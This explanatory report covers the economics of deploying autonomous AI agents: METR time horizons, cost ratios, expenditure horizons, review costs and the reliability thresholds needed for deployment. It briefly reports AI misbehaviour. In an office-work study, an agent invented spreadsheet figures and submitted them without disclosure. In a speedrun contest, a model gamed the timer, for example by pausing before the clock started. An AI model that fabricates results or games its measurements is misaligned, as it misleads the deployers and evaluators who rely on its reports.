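# From technical feasibility to economic viability: forecasting when autonomous AI agents are deployed

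## What separates an agent that can do a task from one that gets deployed?

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Forecasts about such agents estimate either when some agent will be able to do a given kind of work or when organisations will use agents for that work with little supervision. The two dates can be far apart, and people often quote the first as if it were the second.

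A small software bug at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, shows how a gap arises between being able to do a task and being deployed to do it. A step in a data pipeline crashed because it tried to save a chart into a folder that did not exist, and the fix is to add a step that creates the folder. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave this bug to o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and people who maintain the code scored its six attempts as they would score a colleague's. The average was 0.875, on a scale where 0.75 meant usable with small blemishes and 1 meant usable as it stood, so o1 could do this task.

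A maintainer could fix the bug too, in five minutes. Reviewing an agent's attempt took maintainers 3.5 minutes on average across the issues in the experiment, which leaves about a minute and a half to describe the problem, start the agent and clean up after failed attempts. Easy fixes were quicker to review, so the margin on this one was probably a bit wider. METR's staff fixed the bug themselves, and on these numbers they had little reason to use an agent. Agents are much better now than o1 was, but even a better agent could save a maintainer at most five minutes on this fix.

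### Feasible, viable, deployed

Technical feasibility means that some existing agent can do the task to the required standard, whatever it costs. Agents sometimes fall short of this even on work that looks trivial. Another METR issue called for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, but the models of early 2025 failed all of roughly 30 attempts. Feasibility also depends on what the required standard is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models that top its own index of AI capabilities.

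An agent is economically viable when using it costs the deployer less, or earns more, than the best alternative, counting all the deployer's costs. For METR's maintainers, using an agent to fix the folder bug was feasible but barely viable, if viable at all. METR also paid an outside contractor who had never seen the code to fix the bug, and the contractor took 81 minutes. A deployer whose best alternative was that contractor would save a lot of time by using the agent and spending a few minutes reviewing its work. The same agent can therefore be viable on a task for one deployer and not for another, depending on who else each could have asked.

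An agent is deployed when it is in regular use on real work, not just in tests and pilots. A viable agent can go unused for years because managers haven't heard of it, the law requires a human signature, or nobody has the authority to give it access to the accounts. Economists measure this kind of delay as an adoption lag, the time from when a technology first works to when a stated share of potential users are using it. The lag therefore includes both the time it takes for the agent to become worth its cost and the time organisations then take to act.

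Agents can also be deployed before they are viable. Deployers are invoiced for running an agent, but the time staff spend checking its work usually goes unrecorded. Suppose that reviewing and repairing the agent's fixes took six minutes per bug. A team that counted only the invoice and the number of bugs closed would record a saving on each bug while actually losing a minute. Other deployers may know they are losing money and continue anyway, to learn how agents behave or because an executive has announced a programme. A rising count of deployed agents is therefore weak evidence that they are viable. The definition of viability also covers only the deployer's own costs. If an agent's mistakes harm customers or strangers and nobody makes the deployer pay for them, the agent can be viable for its owner but a net loss overall.

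### Why exposure totals cannot date anything

Much of the debate about AI and work rests on exposure, a measure of which tasks a technology could affect. The most cited totals come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers 19,265 tasks that a US government database lists for 1,016 occupations. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. The paper then added up the exposed tasks by occupation and used employment figures to estimate that around 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and around 19% have at least half.

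Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if the software would help a person do it faster. In an occupation where every task is exposed, people could still do all the work, in half the time, with no agent ever working alone. The estimates also leave out the cost of the software. With a language model alone, about 15% of all tasks were exposed. Including tools built on top of the models, some of which did not yet exist, raised the share to between 47 and 56%. Much of the higher figure therefore assumes tool-building and integration that somebody would have to pay for. The researchers declined to predict a timeline for adoption and warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

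Later users of the numbers have often left out the warning. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace how policy papers kept citing the 2023 scores after newer models came out, and they call such scores "signals, not forecasts". The scores also depend on which model does the rating. They describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models as raters and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. The raters disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix physical and mental work. With this much variation, it is hard to say how much work is exposed today, and harder to forecast when agents will take it over.

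Even a perfect count of exposed tasks would not show when agents will take them over. If half of an occupation's tasks are exposed, agents might take them over next year or in twenty years, depending on prices, error rates and how quickly employers reorganise. Including costs can also shrink the total a great deal. Researchers who did this for computer vision found that only 23% of the wages paid for exposed tasks went to tasks worth automating.

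### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is more useful for forecasting because each measurement is for a specific model with a release date. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. (A geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dragging the figure up too far.) The original set had 170 tasks, from one-second choices, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, to projects of around 30 hours. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally METR fits a logistic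 curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. On that curve, the model would finish a four-hour task about one time in five.

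METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to interpret a time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent can work unattended; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so a two-hour task may take an experienced employee only a few minutes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent whose average looks too low to be useful can therefore still be deployed by someone who can tell in advance which tasks it will reliably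 complete.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger task set and put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. By May 2026 that set was becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

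The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. Long tasks are expensive to time, and for the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

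A factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only a little over five months if time horizons double every 131 days. A change in the doubling rate would matter more. Going from 16 hours, the most that the January set can measure reliably, to 167 hours, a working month, takes about 3.4 doublings. That is about 15 months at the 131-day rate and about two years at the older seven-month rate. Equal multiples of task length also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, but this doesn't affect comparisons among recent models, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes.

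All of this concerns work that a program can score. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### The deployer's sum

Whoever decides whether to use an agent is, knowingly or not, working out one inequality. The agent is worth using on a task when

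value gained > running cost + oversight cost + expected loss from mistakes + a share of integration cost

The value gained is what the best alternative would have cost, plus anything extra the agent earns. Running cost is the cost of computing. Oversight cost is the cost of having people check, correct and answer for the agent's work. Expected loss is the chance that a mistake gets past the checkers, multiplied by the damage it does. Integration cost is the cost of connecting the agent to an organisation's data, systems, permissions and procedures. This cost is mostly one-off and is spread across tasks, so it adds very little to each repetition of a job that comes up ten thousand times a year.

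Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google salary. At that rate, it costs about $12 for the maintainer to fix the folder bug by hand and about $8.40 to review the agent's attempt. The remaining $3.60 has to cover the agent's running cost, the time spent writing the request, the failed attempts and some share of the set-up. If the alternative is the contractor, assuming the same hourly rate, the $3.60 rises to about $194, while the costs it has to cover stay the same. In a firm where a second engineer reviews every change, including those that people write, the firm would spend most of the $8.40 anyway, and the agent may be cheaper than even the maintainer.

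A benchmark like METR's supplies only part of this. The success rate bears on feasibility and roughly indicates how often an agent will make mistakes, but not how much those mistakes will cost. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single error, whereas an agent with access to a company's payments could lose more in one bad transfer than it saves in a year. Testers can log the running cost, which for most successful runs in the 2025 paper was under a tenth of the human's pay. The benchmark leaves out the costs of oversight and integration, because a program marks the work and METR gives the agent a self-contained environment with everything it needs.

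Even the value gained is only partly measured, because METR times newcomers, while a firm's best alternative is often someone who already knows the job. On METR's own issues, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Kwa and colleagues timed their reviewers for this reason, and wrote that they planned to combine scoring effort, model cost and success rate into a single measure of cost.

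## Is an agent's work cheaper than a person's?

When an agent can finish a well-specified software task, running it usually costs a few percent of what an engineer would charge. Agents are worse value on open-ended work, such as making fast code faster. In METR's test of this, the best agents matched or beat people on budgets of up to two or three thousand dollars, but on larger budgets people would have achieved more for the money. Both comparisons count only the cost of running the agent, not of checking its work.

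The cost ratio is the cost of running an agent on a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. At a ratio of 3%, running the agent costs $3 for a job for which a person would charge $100. Deployment forecasts depend on whether this ratio rises as agents take on longer tasks. If it does, agents will be able to do tasks of each new length well before most deployers can afford to use them for those tasks, and deployment dates taken directly from METR's time horizons will be too early.

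### Ord's hourly rates

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of agents relative to people is probably rising. Over seven years, the models had grown about 4,000-fold in size, and the amount of text they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of this growth, but nobody had published how much. If the length of task that agents can do triples each year and the cost of such a task also triples, their cost relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster, the best agents become worse value as they become more capable. Ord compares that outcome to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible but not what is practical.

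METR's total spending could not show whether an agent's work is cheaper than a person's. METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after, so the total can be many times the amount needed to reach that performance. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money it may spend per task. For people, the plot is almost a straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. An agent's curve climbs quickly at first and then flattens, until spending more barely extends its time horizon.

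Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost on this chart, where an hour means an hour of the human work that the agent replaces, however long the agent takes. The line that just touches an agent's curve shows the agent's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the agent's sweet spot. Costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for engineers.

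Past the sweet spot, hourly rates climb steeply. Grok 4's rate rose from $0.40 to $13 by the point where its curve levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. By that figure, one attempt at a 90-minute task cost $525 and failed half the time, while an engineer would have charged $180.

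Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. This held at the sweet spots and at what Ord calls saturation points, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that real-world use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

Ord also listed reasons for doubt. The chart covered only a few models, and it plotted cost against horizon, not release date. METR had also based its price estimates for OpenAI's newer models on the prices of o1, an unusually expensive older model. This last problem is serious because o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the upward slope.

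### What GPT-5 spent on a two-hour task

Ord's critics used METR's records of individual runs, which show how much text the agent processed on each task. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a two-hour task would have cost $240.

Prices explain part of this gap. With GPT-5's prices and METR's updated results, a spending limit of somewhat over $10 per task is enough for GPT-5 to reach a horizon of one to two hours. But $10 is nearly eight times $1.29, and the rest of the gap comes from how Ord calculated the hourly rate.

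To draw the chart, METR picks a spending limit, counts every run that has not finished within it as a failure, and fits its usual curve to the results on all tasks to get the 50% horizon. Because the fit includes long tasks, a limit high enough for an agent to finish some eight-hour tasks shifts the whole curve to the right and lengthens the horizon, even though the agent spends no more on two-hour tasks than before.

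Suppose an agent spends $1 on each two-hour task it finishes and $12 on each eight-hour task, or $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. With a spending limit of $12 per task, the eight-hour successes count, and they might raise the horizon to 2.4 hours. Dividing $12 by 2.4 gives $5 an hour, which is more than the agent spent per hour on any task it finished. This happens because the calculation divides the price of an eight-hour task by the horizon across tasks of every length.

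This is roughly what happened with GPT-5. Once the limit passed $10, its horizon grew from about two hours towards three and a half, mostly because of successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across models, the method overstates the typical hourly cost of a successful run near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64. An error that varies this much between models could create a false upward trend or hide a real one.

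### Is the cost ratio rising?

The run records also allow a direct comparison of costs. For recent leading models, the median ratio of a run's cost to the human cost of the same task is about 3%, counting only successful runs on tasks within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon. This ratio shows no upward trend as horizons grow from minutes to hours.

The ratio counts only successful runs, which may be the cheaper ones. A task that the agent could solve only with ten times the computing is recorded as a failure, so its cost is left out. Including the failed runs raises the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but makes little difference for most other models. The ratio also stays below 1 at the 80% horizon, where agents complete most of the tasks and counting only successes therefore skews the ratio less.

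A stricter test sets the budget in advance. Cap the spending on each task at 1/32 of its human cost, which for a two-hour task at $143.61 an hour is about $9. The agent must now finish the task and also stay within the cap:

p(success within the cap) = p(finishes) × p(stays within the cap, if it finishes)

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half. Since 2024 it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, and the pace is almost the same whether cost is capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost or not capped. The tightest cap excludes some expensive models, but the remaining models are enough to sustain the pace. For tasks like METR's, running costs therefore give little reason to expect deployment to fall further and further behind the capability trend.

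The 3% figure is less certain than the lack of a trend. The prices come mostly from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and it listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice what Anthropic charged. METR's data give only one total for the text each agent read and wrote, so the calculation assumes an even split, even though writing costs several times more than reading. The agents also ran in different software set-ups, and their goal was to finish the tasks, not to save money, so a deployer who tried to economise could probably spend less.

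The human cost in the ratio is uncertain too. If METR's human times were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the 3% could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction would make agents look a little cheaper, because tasks that take people longer cost more in wages.

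### How cheap does an attempt have to be?

At a 50% success rate, a deployer needs a fallback. Suppose the agent tries each task once and a person does whatever it fails. Let r be the cost of one attempt as a share of the person's cost, and p the agent's chance of success. Compared with giving everything to the person, the total cost is

r + (1 − p)

so trying the agent first saves money whenever r is smaller than p. With r at 3% and p at 50%, the total is 53% of the human-only cost, a saving of nearly half. With o3 at Ord's $350 an hour against an engineer's $120, r is about 290%, and trying the agent first would more than triple the bill. The two readings of METR's data therefore lead to opposite decisions.

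Under the rule, the saving also depends heavily on who would otherwise do the work. METR's human costs are for newcomers, and its own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. For a deployer who can use someone that fast, a ratio of 3% becomes 15 to 54%. Trying the agent first still saves about a third of the cost at 15%, but at 54% it costs slightly more than giving the work directly to the maintainer.

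Retrying after a failure is of limited help because an agent fails some tasks near its horizon every time. For GPT-5, these are about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts at them would be wasted. If every attempt cost 3% of what a person would and had an independent 50% chance of success, a deployer could retry until one worked and pay 6% on average. These calculations also assume that the deployer can recognise a failure for free, which is rarely true.

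The ratios also come from tasks with complete instructions, which METR calls much cleaner than most paid work. In an ordinary job, a senior engineer might spend half a day working out what the customer wants. An agent without that context could run up a large bill working on the wrong versions of the task, and METR's data would not include that cost.

### Larger tasks and heavier spending

The cost of an agent's work can rise simply because the agent is doing a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more. So although spending per task has clearly gone up, this doesn't by itself show that automation is becoming unaffordable, as many people think. Suppose one model costs $3 to run on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $24 on a task that takes a person eight hours. The agent's cost is eight times higher, but so is the person's, so the ratio between them is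 the same. If the successor cost $240 on the eight-hour task, the ratio would have risen tenfold.

The distinction matters for forecasts because deployers can raise the ratio only so far. Raising it from 3% to 100% multiplies spending by 33, and beyond 100% a person is cheaper. If every eightfold increase in spending doubles the time horizon, which is a guess, spending 33 times as much would make the horizon about 3.2 times longer. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow that much in about seven months without the extra spending. Deployers can get this gain from spending only once, but when a model does longer tasks at the same ratio, the next model can still improve in the same way.

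Some progress has come from heavier spending. For instance, AI systems' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied in part on spending far more on computing relative to the cost of human effort. But if computing near the horizon still typically costs about 3% as much as human effort, most deployers can still get more capability by spending more.

How much a model's results improve when it can use more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) depends on the model and the work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which were 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on expert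 mathematics, command-line work and a broad exam of specialist knowledge, but rose less on the other benchmarks. Newer models usually did better at high limits because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

Some of these gains may not carry over to real work. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each submission whether its answer was right, and it could try up to 999 times. Few deployers can provide such feedback, but an agent breaking into a computer system gets it anyway, because it can see whether it got in. The institute's two cybersecurity tests used this kind of feedback, with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens. Results from low-budget tests could therefore badly understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

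### Office work

METR's cost data cover little work outside software and related fields. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a logo. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and gave the same tasks to four agents.

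The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task when it ran on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% of what the freelancers charged. The agent's costs include the tasks it failed. On tasks that both an agent and a person completed successfully, the agent took 88.3% less time.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent had to enter figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and submitted the spreadsheet without saying so. This is the worst kind of failure for a deployer who plans to give the agent's failed tasks to a person, because the spreadsheet looks finished.

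The freelancers could use AI themselves, and did in about a quarter of their recorded sessions. Those who used it for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who gave it the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug its output. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second group may also have been less expert to begin with, so AI may not explain the whole delay. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably fail less often. With 16 tasks, the study gives only a rough idea of costs across office work, but its ratios are close to those from METR's software tasks.

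### Work with no finish line

All of these comparisons use tasks with a definite end, but in much of research and engineering, more effort keeps improving the result. A team trying to speed up a program, for example, can always look for another improvement. For this kind of work, the choice between an agent and a person depends on the budget.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares agents with people by plotting how much improvement each achieves at each level of spending. Agents typically make quick progress and then stall, while people start slowly and keep finding improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. An agent achieves more than a person for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

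At the expenditure horizon, the agent saves nothing, because a person could achieve the same result for the same price. The saving peaks at a smaller budget, where another dollar spent on the agent starts to buy less improvement than a dollar spent on a person. A sensible buyer would run the agent up to that point and then pay a person to continue. METR's later review of capability metrics describes this peak saving as another way to score agents. It also notes that the expenditure horizon stops being useful if an agent beats people at every budget, because the agent's and people's curves then never cross.

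METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The contest suits the measure because people have already found the easy improvements, progress has been fairly steady, and some of the techniques have spread to much larger models.

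To draw the human curve, METR estimated how much work each improvement took. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. An AI model also estimated the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, and METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 because they were lower than the contributors' own. The combined estimates suggested about 16 hours per 1% speedup. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost of a 1% speedup had stayed surprisingly stable while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

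METR then gave six agents the code behind record 78, from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days with a budget of around $10,000, which included the chips for its experiments. Afterwards, METR re-ran the solutions many times to separate real speedups from lucky timings.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, giving it a horizon of $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, giving it a horizon of $3,300. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have found a speedup of about 4%.

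Some of the agents' gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that the project could accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load the training data, the "coolest one". The maintainer rejected a trick that switched off part of the training just before the finish, which worked only because the agent had tuned it to this target.

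### Why a second run does not double the gain

Even if an agent beats a person with the first $1,000, a firm can't expect to get far more for its money by running the agent ten times at $1,000 each. METR explains why by comparing the work to apple picking. An agent can reach only the low apples and picks them quickly, so a second run of the same agent starts with most of them gone. A person is slower at first but can reach higher branches, and so can carry on for longer.

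GPT-5.5's run on NanoGPT fits this pattern. It produced around 650 versions of the code, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. People more often changed the model's design or the system around it. The apple-picking model also implies that an agent will find less to improve in code that other agents have already improved. By record 78, the NanoGPT code already included some AI-generated improvements, which may have lowered the scores.

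For the same reason, cheaper agents would not change the result much. METR's set-up was wasteful, with 32 chips available to each agent the whole time and experiments making up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. But if an agent stalls at a 1% speedup, a person can match that speedup for $2,500 whether the agent spent $500 or $2,000 getting there. To push the horizon well beyond that, an agent would need to find improvements that current agents miss.

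The estimate of human cost matters far more. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher figure:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost could well be above $2,500. METR's figure leaves out the work behind the published papers that contributors drew on, and one contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year. If the true figure is $10,000, agents are good value on much larger budgets than the headline result suggests. Even then, $14,400 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

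### Newer models, and people working with agents

METR's July runs are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) points out that they did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. On METR's reasoning, this would save money without moving the expenditure horizon much. New kinds of ideas would matter more, and some evidence suggests that newer models produce them.

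Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a similar contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Fulcrum gave each model five runs of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the best performers in METR's test, could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, mainly by starting the training on smaller images. This technique is common elsewhere in image classification, but nobody had used it in the public records for this contest. The idea came up in both older models' runs, but neither model tried it. In one run, Opus 4.8 misidentified an existing solution as already using it.

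Fable 5 also gamed the timer more than the others. By the end of its runs, the timing software showed a 22% improvement, but most of it disappeared when people removed the tricks and timed the best solution again. In the run that produced that solution, Fable 5 had made the program pause for 60 seconds before the clock started, so that the chip could cool down and run faster. In other runs, it submitted the same code repeatedly to try to get a fast machine. Fulcrum measured spending in tokens and has no estimate of what people would charge for the same speedup, so its result can't be converted into an expenditure horizon. The result does suggest that Fable 5 can find improvements that the agents METR tested could not.

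Many firms will have people and agents work together. METR's July test didn't cover this, but METR expects that people who choose well when to use an agent would beat both people and agents working alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

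At $150 an hour, those 3.6 hours are worth $540, so the newer model is cheaper overall if it adds less than that to the running cost. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether either team was cheaper than a person alone.

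## How reliable must an agent be once checking and mistakes are paid for?

On tasks like METR's, running an agent costs about 3% of what a person would charge. If deployers could identify failed attempts for free, an agent that succeeded 5% of the time would be worth trying. Usually someone has to check the work, and paying for a careful review raises the required success rate to roughly 25%. If expensive mistakes sometimes get past the reviewer, the agent may need to succeed more than 95% of the time.

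### When failures are free to spot

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines price and reliability in one number, the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. An agent that costs $12 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $24, because it needs two attempts on average to produce one good result. The paper compares ten language models released between May 2024 and January 2025 and finds that the cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematical problem roughly halved every few months.

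Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the right price only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the buyer can recognise a good result at no cost. To show what happens otherwise, Erol and colleagues told a cheap model to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. One guess in four is right, so a right answer costs as much as four guesses, or about a fiftieth of a cent. The best model that actually tried to answer the questions cost $8.07 per right answer, including the cost of paying an expert for questions it couldn't answer. The guesser looks almost 40,000 times cheaper, but its answers are worthless to anyone who doesn't already know which ones are right. The formula can include the costs of checking and failure, but the main results leave them out.

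### What review does to the saving

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of checking AI models' work. The study collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and typically end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from AI models and a professional. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with its work rated as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

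A professional took 404 minutes on average over one of these tasks, at a cost of $361. GPT-5's attempts cost less than a dollar. But the graders needed 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, which cost $86 at the same wages. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected cost = attempt + review + (1 − w) × cost of a person doing the task

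Here w is the model's win rate against the professional. In another approach, the professional keeps retrying until a result passes. The table shows the cost of a professional working alone divided by the cost of each approach, so a value below 1 means the approach costs more.

| Model | Win rate | No review | One reviewed try | Repeated reviewed tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
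| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o loses money once the cost of reviewing its work is included, although it looks by far the best value without that cost. Review also shrinks GPT-5's cost advantage from 474-fold to a saving of about 15%. Newer models would probably win more often, but even a model that always won would be only about four times cheaper than a professional if expert review still cost $86 per result.

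The estimates are rough, and some of the errors make the models look worse than they are. The study doesn't count the cost of reviewing people's work, which firms often do too. The graders were also comparing several pieces of work, which probably takes longer than reviewing one. On the other hand, the last column relies on each retry having the same chance of success, but agents fail some tasks every time. The models also received complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

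A bigger problem is that the formula treats every loss to the professional as unusable. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing work most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases. By these ratings, roughly four in five of all GPT-5's results were usable, which would raise the saving from 15% to nearly 60%.

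About 3% of the failures, or a little under 2% of all GPT-5's results, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The cost estimates leave out the damage from these failures. If reviewers missed a tenth of them and each missed one cost $30,000, the expected loss would be about $55 per task, slightly more than the estimated $54 saved by one reviewed try with GPT-5.

### A worked example

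The figures in this example are illustrative. A person charges $400 for a task, an agent's attempt costs $12 and a review costs $100. If the review finds a failure, the person does the task after all. With p as the agent's chance of success, trying the agent first saves money if

12 + 100 + (1 − p) × 400 < 400

so the agent must succeed more than 28% of the time. Suppose next that the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $10,000. A failure then costs 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,360 on average, and the agent must succeed about 79% of the time.

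| Cost of attempt | Cost of review | Failures missed | Cost of each missed failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $0 | none | – | 3% |
| $12 | $100 | none | – | 28% |
| $6 | $100 | none | – | 26.5% |
| $12 | $50 | none | – | 15.5% |
| $12 | $100 | one in ten | $10,000 | 79% |
| $12 | $100 | one in ten | $100,000 | 97% |

Halving the cost of review nearly halves the success rate an agent needs, while halving the price of an attempt hardly changes it. The damage from missed failures matters most. Two deployers with the same agent, reviewer and wages could therefore start using the agent years apart if one uses it to write internal summaries and the other to file tax returns.

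The example assumes that the person never makes a costly mistake, which overstates how reliable the agent must be. If the person also made a $10,000 mistake once in every hundred tasks, the agent would need to succeed about 73% of the time instead of 79%.

An agent must be much more reliable to work without review than with it. If a missed failure costs $10,000, the $100 review is worth paying for until the agent succeeds about 98.8% of the time. If a missed failure costs $100,000, that threshold rises to about 99.9%. In the first case, an agent that succeeds between 79% and 98.8% of the time is worth using, but only with review. Forecasts of when firms will use agents should therefore differ from forecasts of when agents will work unsupervised, even for the same task.

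### From time horizons to high reliability

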